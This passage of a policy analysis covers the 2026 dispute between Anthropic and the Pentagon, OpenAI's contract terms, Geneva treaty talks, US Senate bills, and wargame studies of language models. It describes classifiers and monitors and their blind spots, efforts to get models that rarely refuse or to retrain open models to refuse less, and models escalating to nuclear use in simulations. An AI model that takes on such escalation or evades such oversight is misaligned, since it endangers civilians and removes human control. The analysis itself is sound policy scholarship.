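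Another explanation is that "human involvement" covers more than it seems to. The base-defence laser fires without a person approving each shot, but people design it, test it and switch it on. If that counts as involvement, Parnell's statement excludes almost no weapon, since somebody has to launch even a drone that searches for its own targets. If involvement means that a person selects each target, the statement rules out the laser that Michael defended a week later. The two officials' positions are consistent only under the broader meaning, and under that meaning Parnell's assurance does not address Anthropic's concern.

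The Pentagon accepts some public commitments. During the same dispute, a senior defence official told the Washington Post that a human would remain in the loop for all decisions on whether to use nuclear weapons. That pledge is government policy, which a company cannot enforce. Michael similarly offered Anthropic written acknowledgements of the laws and policies that already restrict autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic replied that the offer came with "legalese" that would have allowed the military to ignore the safeguards.

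The Pentagon's refusal is therefore easiest to understand as an objection to letting a supplier hold it to the promise. That objection fits the argument from democratic authority, but the refusal leaves the Pentagon free to change its policy on autonomous weapons whenever it chooses. Officials who want to offer a firm assurance without giving companies a say could ask Congress to write the limit into law.

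## The developers' case for limits, and how their limits differ

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that language models should be kept out of fully autonomous weapons because today's models are too unpredictable to choose targets, and because a large autonomous force would have no soldiers who could refuse an unlawful order. OpenAI announced a similar limit in February 2026, but it signed a contract that permits every lawful use. The two companies also enforce their limits in very different ways.

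### Unpredictable models and soldiers who can refuse

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that puts American troops and civilians at risk. The next day, he told CBS News that AI models have "a basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved in a purely technical way (*Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). A weapon that relied on such a model might shoot a civilian or fire on its own side. In the harbour example, a model could judge a thousand boats correctly in tests and then mistake a rescue launch for an attacker because of a paint scheme that the tests did not include.

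The interviewer objected that Boeing builds military aircraft without telling the armed forces what to do with them. Amodei replied that generals understand aircraft fairly well, but AI is new and the computing power that goes into the models doubles every four months. Amodei also argued that Anthropic is a good judge of what its own models can do reliably. That is a strong reason for the Pentagon to listen to a supplier's warning but a weaker reason to treat it as final, because the Pentagon tests each new model before approving it.

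The oversight argument would apply even to a model that never made a mistake. Amodei described an army of 10 million drones coordinated by one person or a small group, and asked "who is holding the button and who can say no". According to Business Today's (2026) summary of his reasoning, human soldiers can question an unlawful command or refuse to break the rules of engagement. A leader who wants troops to fire on a crowd therefore needs many people to cooperate.

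Requiring a human to select every target would preserve some of this protection. One officer could launch 10 million drones that choose their own targets. If an officer had to select one target for each drone, and each selection took 30 seconds, one officer could handle 1,440 targets in a 12-hour shift. Launching all 10 million would then take almost 7,000 shifts, and any of the officers could refuse.

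Better models would weaken the argument from reliability but strengthen the argument from oversight, since a drone that carries out every order perfectly will also carry out an unlawful one. Human soldiers are not a dependable safeguard, since many have obeyed unlawful orders. Engineers could build drones that refuse certain targets, but whoever controls the software could remove that restriction.

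A greater difficulty for Anthropic is that a large drone force does not need Claude. The drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia apparently chose its point of attack with software on a cheap minicomputer. Withholding a language model therefore does little to prevent the army that Amodei described. Amodei told CBS News that setting such limits is Congress's job in the long run, but that Anthropic was setting its own in the meantime because Congress moves slowly. When the interviewer said that Congress might never catch up with such fast-moving technology, Amodei answered that it only has to catch up once because the serious issues are few.

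### What Anthropic allows

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it supports all lawful uses of AI for national security except fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. By January 2026, its usage policy for Pentagon work permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Amodei told CBS News that the company accepted "98% or 99%" of what the Pentagon wanted to do. This rough estimate fits the wide range of military work Claude was already doing.

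Amodei called partly autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons is not permanent either. Amodei said the United States might need them if its adversaries had them, and offered to help the Pentagon develop prototypes in a sandbox, a closed test environment where mistakes do no harm. He said the Pentagon was not interested unless it could do whatever it wanted from the start.

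How Anthropic's limit applies to operator-supervised weapons is less clear. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. If the harbour drones pick out boats and attack them while an officer watches and can stop each attack, the software selects and engages the targets, but a human is still involved. The limit probably covered some weapons of this kind, because Anthropic would otherwise have had little reason to offer the Pentagon an exception for missile defence. A contract would have needed a more precise definition than Amodei's.

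Some critics think the limit is far too narrow. Tech Justice Law's *Statement* (2026), which accompanied a court brief by four organisations, argues that Anthropic's terms permit mass civilian death of the kind seen in Gaza and Iran. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, argues that the attention to companies' "red lines" hides the more basic problem that inaccurate models already support targeting.

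Khlaaf's objection is hard for Anthropic to answer. If Claude is too unpredictable to choose a target, it can also make mistakes when it summarises the intelligence about that target. Anthropic's position makes sense only if the people who read the summary catch enough of those mistakes.

### The evidence behind the reliability claim

Anthropic set out its technical case in the lawsuit over its exclusion from government work. Co-founder Jared Kaplan declared that language models can produce responses that diverge from their developers' goals or reflect mistaken judgments in the training data. The risk grows when a model acts as an agent with little supervision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also recorded that Anthropic believed, based on its training and testing of Claude, that the model could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given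 how grave a mistake could be.

Little of this concerns weapons directly. The court's statement of facts mentions no test of Claude in a real or simulated weapon, no error rate and no threshold for acceptable reliability. In a January email to the Pentagon, Amodei said the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", which is general knowledge about language models applied to weapons.

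The inference is still reasonable, because a model that misreads instructions in an office can also misread an order to fire. Hegseth himself called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" when the two sides met on 24 February. But general knowledge cannot establish how often a model would mistake a ferry for an attack boat, or whether a tired crew would do so more often. Neither can the tests of coding or office work in system cards, the documents in which developers publish their safety test results.

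*OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards* (Zeff, 2026) reports that more than 30 employees of rival companies OpenAI and Google, including Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic on 9 March. They called developers' contractual and technical limits a vital safeguard while no public law covers the subject. In June, employees of the two companies told the court that lethal autonomous weapons without human oversight pose several risks (Briseño, 2026, *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud*).

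Their support carries some weight because they build such models and their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. However, it is expert opinion and does not replace the missing weapons tests.

### OpenAI's agreement of February 2026

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon no longer uses Claude for most of its classified work, so OpenAI's terms now matter more in practice. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines. The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons, conduct mass surveillance within the United States or automate high-stakes decisions, such as assigning "social credit" scores. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

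The agreement covers only cloud deployment, in which the military reaches the models over a network and OpenAI does not install them on "edge devices", such as the computer in a drone. OpenAI argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on board. A drone does need one if it must keep choosing targets after an enemy jams its radio link. But whether a weapon is autonomous under Directive 3000.09 depends on who selects the target, not on where the software runs. In the harbour, a model in a distant data centre could study the drones' video, pick a boat and send its position to the armed drone. If no person confirmed the choice, the weapon would be autonomous for as long as the link held.

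OpenAI also keeps control of what it calls its safety stack, the protective software around the model. This includes classifiers, which are programs that look for forbidden uses of the model. Fortune (2026) reported in March that OpenAI still planned to build some of the technical systems meant to enforce its red lines. A classifier could flag a request to guide an armed drone without supervision. It would have more trouble with a request for the position of the fastest boat in a picture, because the request does not show whether an officer or a program will act on the answer.

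OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the military, and the company says its safety researchers are also "in the loop". A contract amendment obtained through a lawsuit allows the engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The engineers might notice a forbidden use, but their job is to help the military use the system. The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, so outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI may inspect or whether it can stop a use it objects to.

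The two companies disagree about whose limits are stronger. OpenAI claims its agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's did, because other developers relied mainly on usage policies. In an internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater".

### A limit tied to Directive 3000.09

OpenAI's public red line is broader than the contract language it has published. The red line rules out any use of the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract bars the Pentagon from letting the model "independently direct" such weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore applies only where another rule already requires human control.

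Directive 3000.09 contains few such requirements. For example, if a commander sends drones to hit fast boats along an empty stretch of coast, the directive does not require a person to control each attack. The published clause would therefore apparently let a language model direct those attacks if the weapon had passed its tests and reviews. The clause would have a clearer effect on nuclear weapons, because the Pentagon has pledged to keep a human in the loop for every decision to use them.

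OpenAI says that the Pentagon cannot loosen the limit by changing its policies later, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". The published text supports this only in part. A sentence on testing cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. A government lawyer could read that as whatever policy is in force at the time. This became a practical question in June, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive. If a new version relaxed the rules on human judgment, OpenAI would have a good argument that the old testing rules still applied, but a weaker argument that the old rules on human judgment still applied.

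Even if the contract's reference to the directive were fixed to the 2023 text, the Pentagon could approve an autonomous weapon or waive its senior review. The reference still adds a modest restriction, because skipping the directive's tests would breach OpenAI's contract, and OpenAI says it could then terminate the agreement. A bare "any lawful use" clause would let the Pentagon skip those tests without a breach. The restriction protects the quality of testing more than the role of a human. The cloud-only term probably does more to keep OpenAI's models out of weapons, because it does not depend on the directive. The Intercept (2026) pointed out in March that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract, so both judgments rest on extracts.

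### Later changes, and the terms of Google, xAI and Meta

OpenAI and the Pentagon changed their agreement within days. The version published on 2 March bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explains that the earlier text covered only "private information", which would have left out location and browsing data sold by brokers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. None of these changes concerned weapons. In September an OpenAI spokesperson still described the weapons limit as a ban on using the company's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems".

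Google and xAI have also accepted the Pentagon's standard of any lawful use, but less is publicly known about their terms. The documents that The Intercept obtained on their contracts have no oversight section like the one in OpenAI's. These documents are weak evidence of the companies' current terms, because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks. In 2025 Google dropped its public rule against AI for weapons and surveillance. In February 2026 more than 100 Google employees asked for limits like Anthropic's on the military use of Gemini, according to Fortune (2026).

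In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors. Meta can set conditions in the licence, but users can download the models' parameters and run them on their own computers, where Meta can't monitor for breaches. Anyone with the files can also retrain the models to refuse fewer requests.

### Who can change a limit, and who would see a breach

Developers can limit military use in four ways, and a company may combine several of them.

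| Kind of limit | Who can change it | Who would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The developer, although an existing customer may have to agree | The user, and the developer only if it can see how people use the model |
| Contract clause | The developer and the customer together | The same people, unless the contract gives the developer a right to inspect |
| Technical safeguard | Whoever runs the software around the model | Whoever receives its alerts and records |
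| The model's own refusals | The developer, by training a new version, or anyone who can retrain the model | The user sees each refusal, but a forbidden request that the model fulfils may go unnoticed |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit", which the company could neither enforce technically nor verify by monitoring how the military used Claude. When Bloomberg News asked whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in a strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, Amodei did not know. If the Pentagon had used Claude in an autonomous weapon, Anthropic could probably have learned of it only from a contractor, a leak or a news report.

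A technical safeguard can reveal a breach only to the people who receive its records. Safeguards on the commercial version of Claude detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a monitor that scores each prompt for risk, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

OpenAI's arrangement is stronger in this respect because the company runs its own classifiers and can update them. Trump's June memorandum on national security may have made that control harder to keep. It is unclear whether a classifier that rejects a military request would count as disabling a system that personnel depend on, or whether a stricter classifier would need the government's approval.

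The model's own refusals are the only limit that works without anyone having to detect a breach. They are also imprecise, because the model can respond only to what is in its input. It may refuse to plan an unsupervised attack but still give the position of a boat that will be the target of one. Fortune reported in February that Anthropic had built its two limits into Claude as well as its contracts. The court's later findings make this doubtful for the military version. That version's training may lead it to decline some requests, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

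The Pentagon has sought models that refuse fewer requests. One contract document described custom OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was a draft and that OpenAI rejected the wording. The February agreement for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted its text. The document is therefore good evidence of what the Pentagon asked for, but not of what OpenAI agreed to.

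Anthropic's limit was worded more firmly because it applied regardless of what Pentagon policy required, but OpenAI's is more likely to expose a breach. A supplier that wanted both advantages would need a flat ban in the contract and a way to see how the military uses the model.

### Anthropic's earlier military work

The dates do not support the common objection that Anthropic adopted its principles only after it had accepted classified military work. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024, and Claude Gov followed in March 2025. The court found that the usage policy for Pentagon work had prohibited lethal autonomous warfare throughout. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months, gave it a top-secret facility clearance while those restrictions were in place, and then awarded it the contract of July 2025.

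Anthropic changed how it presented the limit. At first the ban on autonomous warfare followed from broader restrictions. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all of these restrictions for a new deployment on GenAI.mil. In a series of concessions, Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which became famous as its red lines in February.

Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, raises a related objection in The Intercept. The 2025 contracts with all four companies mention refining models for areas including "autonomous systems", which she thinks casts doubt on the limits the companies later announced. The phrase also covers unarmed drones and boats, so it does not prove that Anthropic agreed to work on autonomous weapons. But it shows that the company was willing to work on closely related technology, as does its later bid in the drone swarm contest.

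The stronger criticism is that Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to classified networks where it could neither monitor the model nor switch it off. Those terms are normal for such work, and they help to answer the Pentagon's fear that a supplier could interfere during an operation. But they also meant that Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon to keep to the limit, long before the two sides argued about whether to write it into a new contract.

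## The case for fixing human control in law

Supporters of binding law trust neither a company's limits nor a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite on its own. A treaty or statute would bind future defense secretaries as well as the current one, and it would apply even if a supplier set no limits. Supporters include many governments, campaign groups such as Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which helps victims of war and promotes the law of war.

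The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, with limits on their targets and on the area, duration and scale of their use. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles, for example, could probably stay in service.

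### Judgments that depend on the situation

Whether an attack is lawful often depends on facts that a camera cannot see. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that an army temporarily uses to carry soldiers. The bus looks the same throughout, but it is a lawful target only while the army is using it. A tank is a military objective "by nature", however it is being used, so software that recognises tanks is much less likely to strike something the law protects.

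Attacks on people are harder to judge. The law protects soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering, so a drone that looks for human figures in uniform would have to detect when a soldier has dropped his rifle, or is still holding it but is too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

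One reply is that a commander can make these judgments in advance and choose a place where they will remain correct, such as a stretch of coast while every civilian boat is in port. Another is that machines are getting better at using context. A language model given intercepted messages and hours of video has more information than a classifier given one picture.

The ICRC argues that AI makes weapons less predictable, particularly "non-deterministic" AI, which can give different outputs for the same input. Developers usually run language models with this variation. Engineers can largely turn it off, but a slightly different image or instruction may still change the answer, and testers cannot try every variant. This unpredictability is a good reason for strict limits on where such weapons operate and what they attack, but a weaker reason for a permanent ban, because it would no longer justify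 one if tests showed that a machine recognised surrender as reliably as soldiers do.

### Responsibility for unlawful deaths

Suppose the harbour drones sink a passenger ferry that the officer never saw. Courts generally convict people of war crimes only if they acted with intent or knowledge. The officer meant to hit attack boats, the engineers who trained the model did not know about the ferry, and a court cannot try software. Human Rights Watch has warned of such gaps in accountability. In a statement to the Geneva talks in March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Without that control, it would be unfair to punish the officer for an attack that the officer could neither foresee nor stop.

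Opponents can answer that the state remains responsible for what its weapons do, and that a court could punish a commander who sent the drones into a shipping lane without checking. Ordinary missiles also go astray and kill civilians without anyone committing a crime. This answer works better for states than for individuals. A stray missile has usually malfunctioned, but an autonomous weapon can pick the wrong boat even when no part has failed, so deaths that nobody chose could become more common. A law could narrow the gap in individual responsibility by requiring the armed forces to name an accountable commander before each mission.

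### Dignity

An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said that weapons which deliberately target people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". Behind both statements is the idea that a human should make any decision to kill a person, because only a human can understand what that decision means or show mercy.

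Opponents of a ban can reply that an artillery shell cannot show mercy either, and that the gunner may never see the people in the trench. If an autonomous weapon would have killed fewer civilians, the families of those killed by another weapon might also think dignity a poor reason for not using it. Supporters of a ban can respond that with artillery, a person at least decided to fire on that trench at that moment. Testing cannot settle whether that human decision matters enough to justify extra deaths.

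Better technology would weaken the arguments about judgment and responsibility, but not the one about dignity. Dignity is no reason, however, to ban a weapon that only shoots down missiles. Crewed boats are a borderline case. The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons whose target profile "represents one or more persons", so a drone that searches for a certain shape of hull would apparently be legal, even though its attack could kill the sailors on board.

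### Whether autonomy could spare civilians

The strongest argument against a ban is that it could lead to more civilian deaths. A soldier at a checkpoint who fears a car bomb may fire at a car that fails to stop. A drone has no life of its own to protect, so it can wait until the driver's intentions are clearer. If the enemy had jammed its radio link and no operator could intervene, it could also break off an attack when a child walked into view. The United States has argued in Geneva since 2018 that autonomy in weapons can reduce harm to civilians in such ways.

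The ICRC replies that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought civilians "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" rather than better outcomes. This is a fair warning about promises of cleaner war, but it does not show whether software would have made worse choices, because commanders in those wars chose most of the targets and decided how much harm to accept. The Airwars finding that early military AI did not measurably protect civilians in Somalia has the same limitation.

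Supporters of autonomy have no better evidence. No known published study compares similar attacks with and without a human selecting the targets. Many of the benefits also don't require removing the human. A missile aimed at a truck that an officer chose could carry the same software to break off the attack if a child appears. Autonomy adds protection mainly when a drone loses the link to its operator, and in that case the drone could instead hold its fire.

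### What human control would add to human judgment

"Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition. Diplomats in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) in Geneva use a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group's draft of possible rules, the *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, is a useful guide to what a stricter standard would contain. The table compares it with the Pentagon's directive and adds two changes that the ICRC proposed in August 2026.

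| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Geneva draft and ICRC proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Legal judgment | Whoever authorises or operates the weapon must follow the law of war | A human assesses the legal effects of how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, with due regard for ethics |
| Limits on an attack | A time and area that match the commander's intentions | Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements |
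| Changes during a mission | The weapon stops or gets further input if it cannot stay within its limits | The weapon cannot significantly change its mission limits without a human, even by learning |
| Stopping the weapon | The Pentagon must be able to disengage or deactivate it | Timely deactivation, a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself, or both |
| Permitted targets | Any lawful target | Military objects; the ICRC would allow only those that are military by nature, and no people |

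The directive can permit a commander to send a group of armed drones to attack anything faster than 25 knots along an empty coast until eight o'clock. The Geneva draft could also require the commander to cap the number of attacks. If the cap were four and the group mistook ferries for attack boats, it could sink four ferries before a human had to issue a new order.

The ICRC's rule on targets would change more. A naval patrol boat is military by nature, but a civilian speedboat packed with explosives is military only because of how the enemy is using it. Under this rule, the drones could not select such a speedboat on their own, which would make a harbour harder to defend. An officer could still select each speedboat individually, because the rule covers only autonomous weapons.

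The clause on mission limits matters most for language models. An orchestrator would break the rule if it widened the attack area from the inner basin to the approaches without a human's agreement, even if a new report made that seem sensible. The draft applies to weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention, so it would not cover Maven when Maven only ranks targets.

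The draft does not require a person to approve every attack, because under the same definition a weapon that could fire only after such approval would not be an autonomous weapon. On this point the Geneva text is no stricter than the directive, and most of its measures on control are ones that states "should" take. Its firmer provisions include a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. States also "must" ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command, and investigate possible violations.

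The Geneva definition is also broader because it depends on what a weapon can do, not on the purpose of its design. The chair explained this on the last day of the expert talks, according to a United Nations transcript. A group of drones that could choose their own targets would count as autonomous even if software settings allowed them to attack only boats that an officer had picked. The directive requires the senior review for such drones only if someone intends to use the autonomous mode.

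Governments also disagree about whether the control clause adds anything to existing law. Türkiye put on record that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant direct control. However, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* explains that the chair moved the clause from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. That move suggests the clause does add to existing law.

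### The expert group's report of September 2026

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In 2023 they asked the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding.

Support for negotiations based on the group's text grew from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the philanthropic group Lex International named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents.

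Their reasons differ somewhat. The United States largely prefers that each state set its own controls in line with the law of war, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Russia argues that existing law already governs these weapons. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution do apply whatever the technology, but they do not specify how many attacks a drone may make before a human looks again. The proposed rules would address that question.

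The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, after the United States and Russia had reportedly weakened it. The ICRC had asked states to keep a requirement from the July draft that the weapons' functions be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Huxiu's *致命自主武器管控谈判破裂，美俄联手删除人类审查条款* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that the two countries got three provisions removed in private: those on predictable and reliable operation, ethics, and human review of targets identified by AI. The predictability requirement was probably the hardest for language models to meet, so removing it would make a large difference.

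Two groups that want a treaty judged the result differently. Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not reflect all the progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

### The review conference of November 2026

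The CCW's parties met from 16 November to decide whether to start those negotiations. An Irish-led coalition of 50 states had proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 to produce a draft protocol, a treaty added to the convention. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That is a looser test than endorsing the group's text, so the figure does not show that support had grown by 28 states since September.

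According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week, but by Friday night it had become an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone. Løvold writes for Lex International, which favours a treaty, but other accounts describe the same outcome.

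The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument by consensus. The parties will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended this as a "significant step forward". The mandate does keep the talks going and gives them an instrument to produce. But Russia or the United States can block a binding text in 2028 as easily as in 2026, so the mandate does not bring binding rules closer unless one of them changes its position. Three days later, the ICRC's president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

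Supporters could seek a treaty outside the CCW. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, and in late 2023 the ICRC counted 164 states in favor of a resolution that stressed the urgent need to address autonomous weapons. Such resolutions are not binding, and no Assembly vote to open treaty negotiations is publicly known. Willing states could also negotiate on their own, as they did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

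A treaty without the main military powers would not directly bind the armies most likely to use these weapons. The ICRC hopes a ban can still create a norm that outsiders hesitate to break, and it points to the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which came before those weapons were widespread. But armies could easily do without blinding lasers. Landmines, which armies value, are a better comparison, and in 2025 five European states bordering Russia gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. Inspectors would also struggle to check compliance, because a drone that waits for an operator's approval can look identical to one that does not.

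### Three texts in Congress

American legislation needs no Russian consent. Senators produced several proposals in June 2026, and they differ in how precisely they define the human's role.

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, is a U.S. Senate bill from Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. It would make a designated commander accountable for every engagement or class of engagements, however much AI had contributed to choosing the target. That commander would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". The bill would not require approval of each target, because one decision can cover a whole class of engagements. It defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer with authority over the weapon, who could be a general far from the engagement.

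The HALO Act covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise or recommend targets as well as to engage them. A language model that ranked boats for an armed drone group would therefore fall under its rules on design and record-keeping. It is less certain that the bill covers Maven. Under the bill, showing possible targets to an operator is a function of a semi-autonomous weapon, but a planning tool with no weapon attached may not count as a weapon system.

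The bill would also narrow the exemptions from senior review. A weapon would be exempt as semi-autonomous only if it could not act autonomously, whatever its makers intended. Some base defences would lose their exemption if they fired over densely populated areas.

Its rule for broken radio links is ambiguous. Uncrewed weapons that lost contact would be barred from attacking targets or types of target "that have not been previously selected" by an authorised operator. If the officer had already ordered attacks on any fast boat, a lawyer could argue that the officer had selected that type and that the drones could keep attacking such boats without contact.

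Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, both Democrats, introduced a more permissive bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" as far as practicable, under continuous and rigorous human oversight. It would ban lethal force by autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the directive. The bill divides that judgment into two levels based only on how dangerous a failure would be. It does not specify what a person must do at either level, so the Pentagon would still largely decide what the ban means.

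The Coons-Reed bill goes further than the directive in some respects. Reviews would begin before prototyping and would cover "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, which on its face includes a language model that ranks targets. However, the bill exempts systems that are not weapon systems, and the Pentagon could argue that this exempts Maven. A single official, the under secretary for research and engineering, currently Emil Michael, would make the decision before development. An approval would last three years and extend to "substantially similar" versions, so a supplier might update its language model many times without a new review.

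The bill would also let the Pentagon use a weapon without continuous human monitoring if the defense secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and if no congressional defense committee objected within 30 days. This would give Congress a say before the weapon is used, which existing reporting requirements do not. But in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a veto by one chamber of Congress, so an administration might not accept one from a committee.

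The Senate Armed Services Committee largely followed the Coons-Reed text in its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on 10 June. Arms Control Today reports that the Republican majority accepted it. The committee made the standard more concrete. The draft would require that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. A register would collect failures and near misses. The draft would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would still let it help to target one.

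These provisions cover military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so they are probably as unclear about decision support as the Coons-Reed bill. They would also give much of the work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds. Without enough testers, a legal duty to test language models against adaptive enemies could produce paperwork but little actual testing.

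None of the three texts is known to have become law as of early December 2026. The U.S. Senate referred the HALO Act to the Armed Services Committee on 8 June, two days before the committee finished its own draft, modelled on Coons-Reed. The committee's provisions have the best chance of becoming law, because Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than six decades. The House and Senate have to agree on the final wording, however.

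## Whether language models are reliable enough for weapons

Dario Amodei's claim that language models are not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons rests mainly on general knowledge of how the models behave. No developer, including Anthropic, is known to have published a test of a language model choosing targets for a real weapon. Researchers have tested models with written wargames, legal questions and radar images. The results support Amodei's claim for the models tested, but do not show how often a language model would attack the wrong boat, or whether a human crew would do better.

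### Wargames and simulated crises

Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight invented nations in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Most of the models escalated their conflicts, some entered arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their choices.

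*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one.

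Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. Claude crossed the threshold of using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of those cases, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had ordered a lesser action, which the accident rule escalated to all-out war. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, and it did so once. No model picked any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering, even when it was losing.

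GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of cases without a deadline and in every case with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Even so, a tester who had seen only the games without deadlines would have thought GPT-5.2 was cautious.

The language of the instructions can also affect a model's decisions. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move of a game in which a nuclear strike guaranteed victory and the enemy could not retaliate. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of 30 runs in English but in only 17 per cent in Japanese. Translation errors are unlikely to be the main cause, because launches also fell, from 93 to 37 per cent, in a version of the game where Touchent kept the prompt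 in English and told the model to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

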